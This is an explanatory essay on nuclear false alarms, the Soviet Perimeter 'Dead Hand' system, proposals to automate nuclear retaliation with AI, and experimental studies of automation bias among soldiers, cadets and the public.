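The Soviet Union's Oko satellites watched American missile fields from the side, so that a rising missile would stand out against black space. This angle should also have reduced problems with reflections from clouds and snow, as PBS explains in *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age*. But on 26 September 1983 the system falsely reported a handful of American missiles because sunlight was glaring off high clouds, according to UPI.

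Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was in charge that night and judged the warning false. The Arms Control Association quotes his reason: "when people start a war, they don't start it with only five missiles". He also knew the system was new. Soviet radars could not yet confirm or rule out an attack, because missiles from the American Midwest would have taken some minutes to rise above the radars' horizon.

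It is less clear what Petrov's orders required. The Association reports his claim that he defied standard protocol by refusing to pass the alert to Moscow. In other interviews he said he telephoned headquarters to report a malfunction. These accounts can both be true if he told headquarters about the alarm but did not report it as an attack. Either way, nobody had asked him to fire anything. When he received an award in New York in 2006, Russia's mission to the United Nations responded that no country would use nuclear weapons on the basis of one warning system. Russia was defending its own procedures, but Petrov's superiors would indeed still have had to believe the warning and act on it. He probably spared the Soviet leaders a frightening decision at a tense time, but whether he prevented a war depends on what they would have decided.

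His reasoning would also have misled him in the NORAD control room in 1979, when the screens showed the kind of large attack he expected at the start of a real war.

### The Norwegian rocket, January 1995

On 25 January 1995 Russian radars picked up a large rocket rising off the coast of Norway and heading north. Scientists had launched it to study the northern lights, and Norway had told Russia beforehand, but the notice apparently never reached the radar crews. As far as they knew, it could have been a missile from an American submarine, perhaps the first of an attack. President Boris Yeltsin said he had activated Russia's mobile nuclear command system, the equipment that lets a president order a launch. The crews followed the rocket for several minutes until it was clear it would not come down on Russia.

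Of the five alarms, this is the only one known to have reached a head of state while it was happening. The evidence for that is mainly Yeltsin's own announcement, and he had reasons to appear vigilant because he was fighting an unpopular war in Chechnya. This alarm also differs from the others because the equipment worked. The rocket had a burning motor and gave a true radar echo, so an infrared satellite in the right place would have detected it too. Independent confirmation protects against faulty sensors and misleading signals, but it does not show what a real rocket is for.

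### What one warning is worth

Nuclear attacks are so rare that the doubt about Patriot's missile reports applies far more strongly to nuclear warnings. The calculation below takes one number from the record. The 147 possible threats in 18 months come to 98 a year, and all of them were false as warnings of an attack. Everything else is an assumption for the sake of the example:

- The chance of a real attack is 1 in 1,000 in an ordinary year.
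- A real attack always sets off both kinds of sensor.
- When the first sensor raises a false warning, the second wrongly agrees 1 time in 1,000.
- False warnings arrive at the same rate in a crisis as at other times.

Over 1,000 ordinary years, the first sensor would give 98,000 false warnings and one true one, so the chance that any given warning is real is about 1 in 100,000. The second sensor would wrongly confirm 98 of the false warnings and correctly confirm the true one. A confirmed warning is therefore about a thousand times more likely to be real than an unconfirmed one, but the chance is still only 1 in 99, or about 1%.

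In a week of severe crisis, the chance of attack might be 10%. An average week brings 1.9 false warnings, and the second sensor would wrongly confirm one in 1,000 of them, or 0.0019 a week. The probability that a confirmed warning is real would then be 0.1 ÷ (0.1 + 0.0019), or about 98%.

| | Ordinary year | Crisis week |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor reports an attack | About 1 in 100,000 | About 5% |
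| Both sensors report an attack | About 1% | About 98% |

The sensors give the same output in both columns. A machine that retaliated whenever two sensors agreed would therefore act on a 98% chance that the attack was real in the crisis, and a 1% chance in the ordinary year. On these numbers it would fire by mistake about once every ten years, since 98 false warnings a year times 1 in 1,000 is roughly 0.1. Requiring a third sensor of the same quality would cut that to once every 10,000 years. But the third sensor might be a radar that detects missiles only late in their flight, or one that the attack has already destroyed, and a government that plans to launch on warning has no time to wait for it.

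Designers could instead set the threshold as a probability, so that the machine acts only above, for example, 95%. The calculation then requires an estimate of how likely war was before the warning came, which radar can't measure, so someone has to enter a figure. If officials enter 10% when the true chance that week is 1%, the machine calculates 98% when the right answer is 84%, and about one time in six that it fires, there is no attack. The right answer also falls to 84% if the two sensors share some weakness and wrongly agree 1 time in 100 instead of 1 in 1,000. The events of 1979 suggest how that might happen, because false data that enter a computer after the sensors can look like warnings from all of them at once.

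People have no better estimate of the chance of war than a machine does. But they can use facts that nobody listed beforehand, such as Khrushchev's presence in New York, or the absence of explosions when 220 reported missiles should already have landed. A machine with fixed rules can use such facts only if its programmers thought of them. Whether AI would have caught these errors is a separate question.

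The assumption about crises is probably too optimistic, because both sides move forces and test equipment when they expect a war, and frightened officers may treat weaker signals as threats. False warnings occurred during the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, some involving NORAD, and remained almost unknown for many years.

### Near misses, or a system that worked?

Hart and Goldwater wrote that "in no way can it be said" that the United States came close to unleashing nuclear war in June 1980. The equipment produced an error, people recognised it, and only people could order action. Hart and Goldwater considered starting the bombers' engines a sensible precaution, since a bomber on the ground is an easy target and an attack would have required many more steps. Brown (1980), in *False Missile Alerts*, advised Carter to tell the public that there was "no chance" of irretrievable action on ambiguous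 computer data. A writer for Warrior Maven who wants to keep America's land-based missiles says that nobody he has asked in almost 40 years knows of such a conference in which a president had to consider using nuclear weapons.

Others in government were less calm. GAO wrote that the false messages "nearly caused an international crisis". Four years later, its head told Congress that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions" and that false events had not stopped (Bowsher (1985), in *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System*). He also reported that NORAD and the other three command posts processed data differently, so they could reach different assessments from the same input. GAO had been criticising NORAD's computers since 1978 and may have welcomed a dramatic example. But a week before Brown recommended those reassuring lines, he had told Carter that the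 situation was "very serious" and that the fixes should get as little publicity as possible.

Part of this disagreement is about what "close" means. Hart and Goldwater pointed to the many steps that remained before a launch. Their critics ask how reliable those steps would have been in worse circumstances. Wright (2015), in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, thinks low tension made it easier to be sceptical in 1979. Scott Sagan points out that a Soviet missile test might have coincided with the false data, or officers might have been more nervous during a political crisis. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, argued that the safeguards grew weaker in the late 1970s, when American war plans added an option to launch while under attack.

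The danger also depends on the other side's warning system. Soviet officers might have detected American bombers preparing to take off, and could not have known that a chip was responsible. When reporters asked the Pentagon in 1980 whether this could set off a chain reaction, an official said he hoped the Soviets had "as secure a system as we do". The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, had already written to Carter that the November alarm was "fraught with a tremendous danger". The State Department's *TNF* (1979), a telegram to America's NATO mission, treated his complaint mainly as an attempt to turn the allies against new missiles in Europe.

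In June 1980, Odom compared American plans for nuclear war with the German and Russian war plans of 1914, which nobody could reverse once they had begun. He wanted forces and leaders that could survive a very large attack and respond at a time of the president's choosing, "not in the five or ten minutes provided by NORAD" (*Missile Attack Warning System Deficiencies*). Schelling had recommended much the same in 1958.

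The evidence from the nights in question favours Hart and Goldwater. The sensors were blank, the officers could see that, and nobody prepared a launch. But this was a fairly easy test, because random twos look little like an attack. Hart and Goldwater themselves questioned whether the same officers could have dealt with a real attack that arrived in the middle of false data. Brown similarly worried that repeated false alarms might lead people to ignore a true one.

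### Only the harmless cases survive

All five alarms ended without a launch, but five successes would be weak evidence that human judgment is reliable, even in an ordinary trial. Officers who wrongly confirmed one serious false alarm in ten would still get five in a row right 59% of the time, and officers who wrongly confirmed three in ten would do so 17% of the time.

Investigators could study the *Vincennes* and Patriot shootdowns afterwards, but a mistaken nuclear launch would probably have killed the people who kept the records and most of those who might have read them. Historians can therefore only find a past without such a launch, whether the chance of one was 1% or 30% at each false alarm. We know from the record that people can catch these errors, but we can't use it to estimate how often they would fail to.

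Secrecy also limits the record. The public did not learn of the alarm of 28 May 1980 until 2012, and Soviet and Russian archives have released far less than American ones. Blair wrote in the early 1990s that failures had continued after 1980 without setting off alerts.

The known false alarms also varied in how hard they were to judge. In 1979 and 1980, officers had other sensors that were working normally and contradicted the alarm. Petrov had to dismiss a warning of only five missiles, though relations were bad after Soviet fighters had shot down a Korean airliner less than four weeks earlier. There is no known case of satellites and radars both falsely reporting a large attack in a week when leaders already expected war. On the numbers above, officers who believed such a warning would be right about 98% of the time, and would have little way to recognise the other 2%.

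## Has any state automated nuclear retaliation?

The Soviet Union came closest to automating nuclear retaliation. In the 1980s it deployed Perimeter, also known as Dead Hand, which could send a launch order to the surviving missiles after the leadership was gone. On the best evidence, a crew in a bunker still had to give that order. Perimeter was a response to the threat of decapitation, an attack on a country's leaders. A government can avoid acting on a false warning by waiting until warheads explode, but by then the people who would order a reply may be dead, and a rival who thinks decapitation would work has more reason to strike first.

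### Ways to keep a reply possible

Launch on warning is meant to get the order out while the leaders are still alive. Varfolomei Korobushin, a former deputy chief of staff of the Soviet Strategic Rocket Forces, described the timing in a 1992 interview printed in *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, 1995). Satellites would detect American missiles about 30 minutes before impact, and radar would confirm their course about 14 minutes before. The order would take 13 seconds to reach the launch sites, and the missiles would need 60 seconds to get ready. If the leaders took ten minutes to decide after the radar confirmation, they would have less than three minutes to spare. A missile from a nearby submarine could arrive before these steps were finished.

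Korobushin said the whole control system had been built for this kind of launch. Podvig (2025) disagrees in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*. He writes that Soviet planners considered launch on warning in the late 1960s but chose to absorb an attack and then retaliate, partly because their radars would detect missiles too late. After an alarm, leaders could issue a "preliminary command" that made the forces able to launch, but they would normally wait for nuclear explosions on Soviet soil before ordering a launch. *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces*, a chapter in a 2001 book that Podvig edited, gave launch on warning a larger role in the Soviet plan, so specialists' views of that plan have changed. Since 2020, Russia's published doctrine has listed reliable data on a missile launch as a ground for using nuclear weapons. Podvig thinks this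 may be meant mainly to keep an attacker uncertain.

Predelegation lets someone other than the national leader give the order. President Dwight Eisenhower approved instructions in the late 1950s that allowed certain commanders to use nuclear weapons if an attack left no time to get his decision. According to Blair's *Russia's Doomsday Weapons* (1993), American commanders held such authority until at least the mid-1980s, for cases where they had lost contact with national leaders and there were signs of nuclear explosions on American soil. Blair adds that the military had all the codes it needed, so a commander would not have had to wait for one from the president. The danger is that an officer might misjudge the situation or start a war on purpose.

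Airborne command posts keep decision-makers out of reach of an attack. The United States kept a Strategic Air Command plane in the air at all times from 1961 to 1990, with a general on board. The Soviet Union planned to use aircraft and trains as command posts in a crisis. A plane helps only if someone aboard has authority to order a launch, so it works best with predelegation.

| Arrangement | Timing of the reply | Who decides | Typical mistake |
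|---|---|---|---|
| Launch on warning | Before warheads land | Leaders, within minutes | Replying to a false alarm |
| Predelegation | After losing contact with leaders | Commanders chosen in advance | Misreading the situation, or acting without cause |
| Airborne command post | During or after the attack | Leaders or officers on board | Acting on scraps of information |
| Perimeter with a crew | After explosions and loss of contact | Officers in a bunker | Taking an accident for an all-out attack |
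| Perimeter without a crew | After explosions and loss of contact | Nobody, once it is on | The same, with no one to notice |

### How Perimeter worked

Blair, Podvig and the 2001 chapter describe much the same sequence:

1. In peacetime the equipment cannot pass on a launch order. In a crisis the leadership switches the system on, and authorises a reserve command post to act under stated conditions. In Blair's account, the General Staff does this by sending part of the unlock codes to a radio bunker south of Moscow.
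2. Sensors look for the effects of nuclear explosions on national territory, such as ground shocks, light, radiation and air pressure.
3. The equipment checks whether the bunker can still reach the leadership and the General Staff. If it can, the decision stays with them.
4. If the sensors report explosions and the lines are dead, the duty crew can order a launch.
5. Command rockets, which carry radio transmitters, take off and broadcast the order and the codes over the missile fields for 20 to 50 minutes.
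6. Surviving missiles in their silos receive the signal and launch, even if the local crews are dead.

On 13 November 1984 American intelligence tracked two Soviet missiles launched 40 minutes apart. Blair later learned that this was a test of the system. The radio station near Moscow sent the order to a rocket at the Kapustin Yar test site. From space, the rocket relayed it to a missile in Kazakhstan, which then flew to Kamchatka in the far east. The test showed that a command rocket could launch a distant missile, but not that sensors could start the process, because the General Staff had activated the station.

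### Who made the last decision?

Accounts of step 4 conflict. Several come from Soviet officials whom Hines and colleagues interviewed for the Pentagon, and Burr and Savranskaya (2009) summarise these in *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure*. *Dead Hand Revealed* (2010) reports the version of Vitalii Kataev, a Communist Party adviser on defence industry. The journalist David Hoffman, who wrote a history of the system, gave his own account in an interview with Daily Kos (2009).

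| Who | Account of the final step |
|---|---|
| Korobushin, rocket forces general | Automatic, with "no need for anyone to push a button", but switched on only in a crisis |
| Kataev, party adviser | Sensors could fire the command rockets once leaders had lifted a block |
| Viktor Surikov, missile engineer | His team designed a sensor trigger, but the military turned it down |
| Andrian Danilevich, general | Work on an automatic version stopped because it was too dangerous and unreliable |
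| Blair | A small team carried out mechanical procedures and machines did the rest |
| Hoffman | Duty officers worked through a checklist of three conditions. Planners had dropped full automation as too risky |
| Podvig | The system never operated automatically, but how much freedom the crew had is unknown |

Korobushin and Surikov contradict each other directly. Surikov told Hines and colleagues in 1993 that two senior officials had approved his trigger, but that Marshal Sergei Akhromeev, the chief of the General Staff, then rejected it on Korobushin's advice. Surikov is more believable because he was admitting that his own design had been rejected. The disagreement may be smaller than it looks, since both records are summaries written from notes, and a note-taker could easily confuse a system that launches everything automatically after a crew gives the order with one that needs no crew.

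Podvig cites Soviet documents, which are better evidence than anyone's memory. They show that officials in the 1980s discussed switching on an automatic mode in a "threatening period" and telling the adversary they had done so. The idea did not win enough support among the leadership. The 2001 chapter describes another rejected plan, in which the command rockets would have launched unless someone sent an order to stop within a set time. Planners feared that they might be unable to stop the launch.

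The Soviet Union seriously considered automating retaliation and probably decided against it, leaving the launch decision to officers in a sealed bunker. With dead telephone lines and sensors registering nuclear explosions, they would have had almost no other evidence to check the machine's report against. If their orders were to launch once every item on the checklist was met, the Soviet Union had in effect delegated the decision to the machine, even with a person in the loop.

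Even less is known about Perimeter's status today. In 2001 Podvig and his co-authors described it as a backup communication channel that needed a human order. In ABC News' *Russia's 'Doomsday Machine' Still Ready for Action?*, the journalist Nicholas Thompson said it was still in place but on lower alert. Viktor Yesin, who commanded Russia's missile forces in the 1990s, has more recently described it as improved and working. His claim is plausible, but a former commander has good reason to want foreigners to believe it.

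### The case that it calms a crisis

Perimeter may have made Soviet leaders less likely to launch in a hurry. *Inside the Apocalyptic Soviet Doomsday Machine* (Thompson, 2009) attributes this claim to Valery Yarynich, a former colonel in the rocket forces, and Alexander Zheleznyakov, another Soviet source. In a passage quoted in WarfareSims' *Perimeter, again*, Zheleznyakov says the aim was "to cool down all these hotheads". A leader who received an uncertain warning could switch the system on and wait to see whether anything exploded, because the reply to a real attack would come even if he was dead.

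A simple calculation shows how leaders might decide whether to launch on a warning. Let *p* be the chance that the warning is real, *r* the chance that the country can still retaliate if they wait, and *K* how bad they think starting a war by mistake would be compared with failing to answer a real attack. Launching at once avoids an expected loss of *p* × (1 − *r*) from being unable to retaliate, but adds an expected loss of (1 − *p*) × *K* from starting a war by mistake. They launch if the first loss is larger than the second, which happens when *p* is above *K* ÷ (*K* + 1 − *r*).

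Suppose *K* is 1. If leaders think they have a 30% chance of retaliating after an attack, they launch when a warning is more than 59% likely to be real. If Perimeter raises that chance to 90%, they wait until the warning is 91% likely to be real. In the previous section's example, a confirmed warning was 84% likely to be real, so leaders with Perimeter would wait and leaders without it would launch. At 98%, the figure for a severe crisis, both would launch, so Perimeter gives leaders a reason to wait but does not ensure that they will.

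The argument doesn't require full automation, because leaders could also trust a bunker crew, a general in an aircraft or a submarine captain to retaliate after their death. Much of the evidence for it comes from people who worked on the system or defended it. If Korobushin was right that the rest of the control system was built to launch missiles before incoming warheads hit, Perimeter was a reserve in case that failed, and Soviet leaders would still have had only minutes to decide.

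### The case that it adds a path to war

Perimeter is much better protected against false alarms than a machine that retaliates on warning. Nothing exploded in any of the false alarms described in the previous section, so none of them would have met its conditions. The system could still go wrong in other ways, for example if a single nuclear explosion in Moscow, from an accident or a terrorist's bomb, killed the leadership and cut the lines of communication at the same moment. This would meet every condition, but the sensors could not identify who was responsible.

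Living leaders could choose not to retaliate. Podvig reports that Soviet leaders might not have retaliated for a single missile, or even a single explosion, because they would have presumed it was an accident. An automatic system would have removed that choice unless its programmers had anticipated such a case.

The main safeguard was that the system normally stayed off. When the interviewer asked whether an earthquake could trigger it, Korobushin answered that it would be activated only during a crisis. Kataev, who was in the room, then said his department had regarded the early 1980s as a crisis, even a "pre-wartime period", and had kept someone on duty every night. He did not say that anyone switched Perimeter on. But if a crisis lasted for years, the system could stay on throughout, when accidents and misunderstandings would be most dangerous.

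Nobody outside the programme can say how large the risk was. Soviet designers aimed to make an unauthorised launch about as unlikely as a catastrophic collision with a large asteroid, according to an interview Podvig conducted, but no test could have confirmed that they succeeded. Blair thought the danger of an accidental launch was impossible to know but clearly rose in a crisis. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation worried instead that the system could leave the decision to one man in a bunker.

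### The doomsday machine

In his book *On Thermonuclear War* (1960), the American strategist Herman Kahn imagined an extreme form of automatic retaliation, a computer connected to a device that could destroy all human life. If the computer detected, for example, five nuclear explosions over the United States, it would set off the device, and nobody could intervene. The threat would be believable because no one would have to choose suicide after an attack. Kahn used the idea to show that a deterrent can be too automatic. He argued that no government should accept one that would kill everyone if it failed.

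Perimeter was less extreme than Kahn's machine, since it would have fired ordinary nuclear missiles and its owners could leave it off. But the Soviet Union kept it secret, a defect that Kahn's machine did not have. In the 1964 film *Dr. Strangelove*, the title character complains that a doomsday machine is pointless if nobody knows about it. P. D. Smith makes the same complaint in *the dead hand* (2009) and notes that neither George Shultz, Ronald Reagan's secretary of state, nor James Woolsey, a former CIA director, had heard of Perimeter when Thompson asked them. Woolsey's ignorance is odd, since he was running the CIA when Blair described the system in the New York Times.

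Suppose Perimeter raised the chance of Soviet retaliation from 50% to 95%. An American president who had never heard of it would still have planned on 50%. The president would have been no less likely to attack, and an attack would have been more likely to destroy both countries.

In a passage quoted in The Dish's *The Soviet Doomsday Machine* (2009), Thompson gives three reasons why the Soviet Union kept Perimeter secret. It was secretive by habit, it feared that the Americans would find a way to disable the system, and it had built the system partly to restrain its own side. The last reason at least partly answers Strangelove's objection to secrecy, since Perimeter could calm Soviet leaders without anyone else knowing about it. But the officials who proposed announcing the automatic mode evidently wanted it to deter Americans too.

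### An American dead hand?

In *America Needs a "Dead Hand"*, the American deterrence specialists Lowther and McGiffin (2019) proposed a more ambitious system than Perimeter. They argued that new Russian and Chinese weapons might leave a president too little time to respond, citing an estimate that a hypersonic cruise missile could arrive six minutes after launch. They also feared stealthy cruise missiles that are hard to detect. Under their plan, the president would decide in advance how to answer each kind of attack, and an AI system would detect an attack, choose the matching response and direct the forces to carry it out.

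Perimeter was designed to act only after it detected explosions and lost contact with the leaders. Lowther and McGiffin's system would act on its own assessment of incoming weapons, so a false alarm could cause it to fire while the president was alive and reachable. Lowther and McGiffin accept that AI often fails and that it can't learn nuclear war through practice the way a program can learn the board game Go.

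They also set out three alternatives: forces that could survive a first strike, such as missiles on trucks and trains; a policy of striking first when intelligence shows that an attack is imminent; and placing American missiles close enough to rivals to put them under the same time pressure, in the hope that they would negotiate. They did not insist on the AI option and said their main concern was that current plans ignored the problem. Survivable forces, which Schelling recommended, seem the better answer. Automation also does little about the stealthy missiles, because software cannot respond to an attack that no sensor has picked up, though it might find faint signals that people would miss.

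The proposal drew quick opposition. O'Brien (2019), in *Whither Skynet?*, replied that the idea "should remain a dead issue", and Field (2019), in *Strangelove redux*, pointed out its similarities to the Soviet system. Jessica Cox and Heather Williams, who see many uses for AI in nuclear forces, wrote in 2021 that "we cannot outsource nuclear decision-making". In 2025 the essay *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* stated that there was no serious proposal to let a computer decide on a launch. Lowther and McGiffin had made one in a respected defence journal, but the statement reflects how little support they found.

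The same essay argues that an AI combining all the warning data would almost certainly have treated the simulated attack of November 1979 as real. That is probably right if the AI received only NORAD's processed data, but not if it also received data directly from the satellites and radars, as some officers did.

Rendall and colleagues suggest that weaker states that are losing ground may find automation more tempting. The Soviet Union was in roughly that position in the early 1980s, when it feared new American missiles in Europe.

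### Would an automatic threat frighten anyone?

A government might also automate its nuclear weapons to make an opponent back down. In the game of chicken, two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. If one driver throws out the steering wheel and the other sees it, the other has to swerve to avoid a crash. In *Out of the Loop*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) tested whether handing the launch decision to a computer has the same effect.

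They asked British participants to imagine that Russia invades Estonia, a NATO member, in 2030. In the first version, Vladimir Putin warns NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against his forces but does not mention nuclear weapons. Participants then read a version in which he threatens to fire at least one nuclear weapon at Britain and other European countries if NATO uses them. Some participants read that Putin keeps control of the launch, while others read that an AI system will launch automatically and that British and American intelligence agencies confirm it is switched on.

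The first of three studies, in September 2023, had 800 participants from the public. The second, in February 2024, had about 1,060. It dropped a line that might have exaggerated the contrast by saying that a computer rather than Putin would make the final decision. The third, in October 2024, had 117 Members of Parliament, who read both nuclear threats in random order. The table shows the effect of automating the threat, compared with leaving Putin in control.

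| Effect of automation on | Public, 2023 | Public, 2024 | MPs, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived chance that Russia carries out the threat | Up 12.3 points | Up | Up 0.6 points, not significant |
| Support for defying the threat | Down | Down, not significant | Down 0.18 on a 7-point scale |
| Perceived chance of an accidental launch | Up 13 points | Up | Up 1.6 points, not significant |

In the first study, 20% of those who read the automated version strongly opposed defying Putin, compared with 10.9% of those who read the other version. Among MPs, support for defying him was about 9 percentage points lower when the threat was automated, which is equivalent to ten or eleven people in a group of 117.

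The MPs' answers are puzzling because automation made them less willing to defy Putin, even though it didn't make them think a nuclear strike was more likely. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs were less sure of their estimates when a computer was involved, or thought backing down would be easier to explain to voters. Either is possible, but the group was so small that the result needs to be replicated before it informs policy.

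Stating the nuclear threat openly often had as much effect as automating it. In the first study, 35% of participants thought a nuclear strike was likely after the vague warning and 56% after an explicit threat. Explicit threats also made the public more willing to spend heavily on defence, so a government that used them might face a stronger opponent later.

The imagined computer would use nuclear weapons first, against an enemy that had used only conventional ones, so the scenario is not retaliation in Perimeter's sense. It also removes the hardest part of making such a threat, because intelligence agencies had told participants that the system was on. A real government would have to prove that it had given up control and had no hidden way to take it back. A rival would find this as hard to check as a promise to keep human approval.

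## Does a person who approves a machine's output still make the decision?

A person who approves a machine's output still makes the decision if they would have refused a wrong output. The officers in Perimeter's bunker would have had little way to spot one. Recent experiments suggest that future officers are better than civilians at catching wrong outputs, and that soldiers sometimes trust machines less than human colleagues, but none tested a crew in combat.

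### Too much trust and too little

Automation bias can lead to two kinds of error. In an error of commission, a person follows a wrong output. The British Post Office prosecuted 736 of its branch managers because its staff believed faulty accounting software over substantial evidence that the managers had stolen nothing. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the machine gave no alert. Kahn and colleagues, who compared Aegis with Patriot, describe the first fatal American crash involving Tesla's Autopilot, in 2016. The driver was watching a film when the software failed to distinguish a white trailer from the bright sky.

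Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to reject a machine's advice despite evidence that it is reliable. It often begins when someone sees the machine fail, even if it rarely fails.

An officer shows bias by ignoring evidence against a machine's answer, or by not looking for any when there was time. Agreeing with a machine that turns out to be wrong does not prove bias. If a system is right 98 times in 100 and the officer has no other information, accepting its answer is the best bet.

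### What changes how much people check

Checking a machine's output takes longer than accepting it, so time pressure usually pushes people towards accepting it. *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem* (Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini, 2026) distinguishes a shortage of time that comes from the situation, such as a missile in flight, from one that commanders create by expecting staff to keep up with the software. Commanders can end the second kind with an order.

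A heavy workload has a similar effect. A busy officer tends to work from what is on the screen, forget what is missing, and start any further thinking from the machine's answer. Fear of blame also discourages officers from overruling the machine, because a wrong override would be their own mistake, while they could blame the software if they had gone along with it.

A machine's good record can make people less careful. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a review by Lyell and Coiera, who found that people made more errors of this kind when automation was always highly accurate than when its accuracy varied. People also lose skills they no longer use. The Australian Army Research Centre's *Do AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?* describes a fear of "moral deskilling", in which soldiers who leave hard choices to software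 get worse at making them.

High stakes can push the other way, because people are often reluctant to rely on a machine when a mistake could kill someone.

### Friend or enemy in ten seconds

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports an experiment in which about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, tried to tell their own country's military aircraft from an enemy's. Participants first practised on five aircraft with no time limit and learned whether each answer was right. They then had 10 or 7 seconds to identify each of ten more aircraft, with some features hidden.

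After most answers, an AI system or a human analyst recommended an identification, and participants could change their minds. The instructions described the adviser as either extensively tested and trained or still in testing and training. Horowitz and Kahn chose at random whether the advice was right.

Participants changed their answer in 23% of the rounds with advice. When the advice came from AI, the rate was 20% for those with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25% for those in the middle and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their understanding. Confidence also mattered, as people who got every practice aircraft wrong changed their answer after AI advice more than 25% of the time, compared with 18% for those who got all five right.

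Changing an answer was often sensible, since some of the advice was right. Participants averaged only 53% during practice, barely better than guessing, and someone who is guessing has good reason to follow a well-tested adviser. A more useful measure is the share of changes that corrected a mistake rather than spoiling a right answer. Among people who did badly during practice, this share rose from about 50% to nearly 70% as AI background increased. That is better evidence that knowledge helps than the drop to 16%, which depends on the few people with very high AI background scores.

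### West Point

In May 2025, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The last three rows of the table cover only AI advice in the easier rounds, where participants could see enough to check the advice.

| | Cadets | Public |
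|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Switched to a wrong answer on AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| The same, among rounds with wrong advice, adjusted for differences such as practice scores | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Did not switch when the AI was right | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the public. They also switched nearly twice as often when the adviser had been extensively tested, while the public hardly distinguished between tested and untested advisers.

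Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin treat the last row as algorithm aversion, and their conclusion that it was far more common than automation bias in both groups is doubtful. They counted 516 rounds for the cadets, about as many as all the easier rounds with AI advice (236 cadets × 5 rounds × 4/9 ≈ 524). The count therefore seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the cadet. A cadet who was right, heard the AI agree and kept the answer would count as rejecting good advice. The figures for wrong advice don't have this problem, because nobody can switch to an answer they have already given.

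The cadets' advantage over the public may come from their training, but Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin say they cannot prove it. The cadets volunteered in return for a little course credit, and they took the survey three years after the public did, when AI was much more familiar.

### Israeli soldiers and American colonels

For *Black Box Warfare* (2026), Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross built a close replica of a real AI targeting system and ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel, according to the abstract reproduced in *AI for Military Support* by Schneier (2026). Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the software, especially if the strike would cause heavy civilian harm. More detailed information removed the difference. Shereshevsky (2026), in *The Effect of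 Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, reports no evidence of automation bias but warns that this is a single study with clear limitations.

The result counts against the idea that soldiers automatically defer to AI. It is weaker evidence on whether they check enough, because a soldier who approves 80% of the targets proposed by colleagues and 70% of those proposed by software may be checking neither properly.

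*AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) reports an October 2023 survey of officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges. The officers rated their trust in imaginary AI systems on a scale from 0 to 1, averaging 0.70 for the most precise systems and 0.59 for the least precise. They also trusted AI more for collecting intelligence than for strikes. But these are opinions, and an officer who expresses caution in a survey may still approve whatever a real system recommends.

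### What the experiments leave out

The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute to act and believed a missile might be coming at them. The cadets who took the survey risked nothing and typically finished it in 12 minutes. Fear and exhaustion might make people rely on a machine more or make them distrust it, and a survey can't show which.

The aircraft experiments also left out the machine's track record. The advice was wrong about half the time, and participants had no past experience of the adviser. Lyell and Coiera's review suggests that an operator who has watched a system be right for six months would check it less. The West Point study could not detect errors of omission either, because participants could revise an answer only after receiving advice.

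Participants also worked alone, while members of a crew can question each other. The Modern War Institute's *When AI Is Wrong, Will Our Leaders Know?* describes NASA experiments with airline-style flight crews, some of whom used electronic checklists with automated cues. When the cues were wrong, these crews made the corresponding mistake more often than crews with paper checklists, and they talked less before deciding. A crew may therefore check a machine less well than tests of its individual members would suggest.

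### Ten wrong approvals or eighteen

In a hypothetical example, an officer reviews 1,000 recommendations from a system that is right 98% of the time, so 20 of them are wrong. With enough time, the officer catches 10 of the errors and approves the other 10. With a tenth of that time, the officer catches only 2 and approves 18.

If the officer never rejects a correct recommendation, the approval rate is 99.0% with enough time and 99.8% without it. An inspector reading the log could easily miss this difference, even though the hurried officer is hardly a safeguard.

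A commander who shortens reviews probably wants more cases reviewed. In the time that 1,000 careful reviews take, the hurried officer gets through 10,000 cases and approves 180 errors. Shereshevsky considers the growing number of targets a deeper problem than automation bias, even if every target is lawful. He contrasts a human process that finds 100 targets a year with an AI system that finds 50 a day. Armies have spared many targets that the law of war permits them to attack, partly because they lacked the means to find and strike them all.

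### When a required human makes things worse

The officer may also reject correct recommendations. If the careful officer rejects 3% of the 980 correct ones, that adds about 29 mistakes to the 10 wrong approvals. The total of about 39 is nearly twice the 20 errors the machine would have made alone.

The machine makes 49 correct recommendations for every wrong one, so the officer reduces the total number of mistakes only if the share of correct recommendations rejected is less than the share of errors caught divided by 49. This limit is about 1% for the careful officer and 0.2% for the hurried one. If a wrong strike does ten times as much harm as a missed target, the limits for reducing total harm rise to about 10% and 2%. On a ship under attack, however, rejecting a warning of a real missile could be worse than approving a false one, which strengthens the case for letting the machine fire.

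The philosopher Jovana Davidovic argues that safety is no reason to require human approval if tests show a weapon is safer without it (*What’s Wrong with Wanting a “Human in the Loop”?*, 2022). Lushenko cites research in which people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone, so adding human approval could make a weapon less safe in practice.

Davidovic also thinks testing can make approval meaningless. For example, operators might keep rejecting correct targets that stand beside something resembling a school bus. If developers remove that object from the display, the operators correctly agree with the machine more often. The system becomes more accurate, but the operators lose some of the information they might have used to object, and the display may one day leave out a real school bus.

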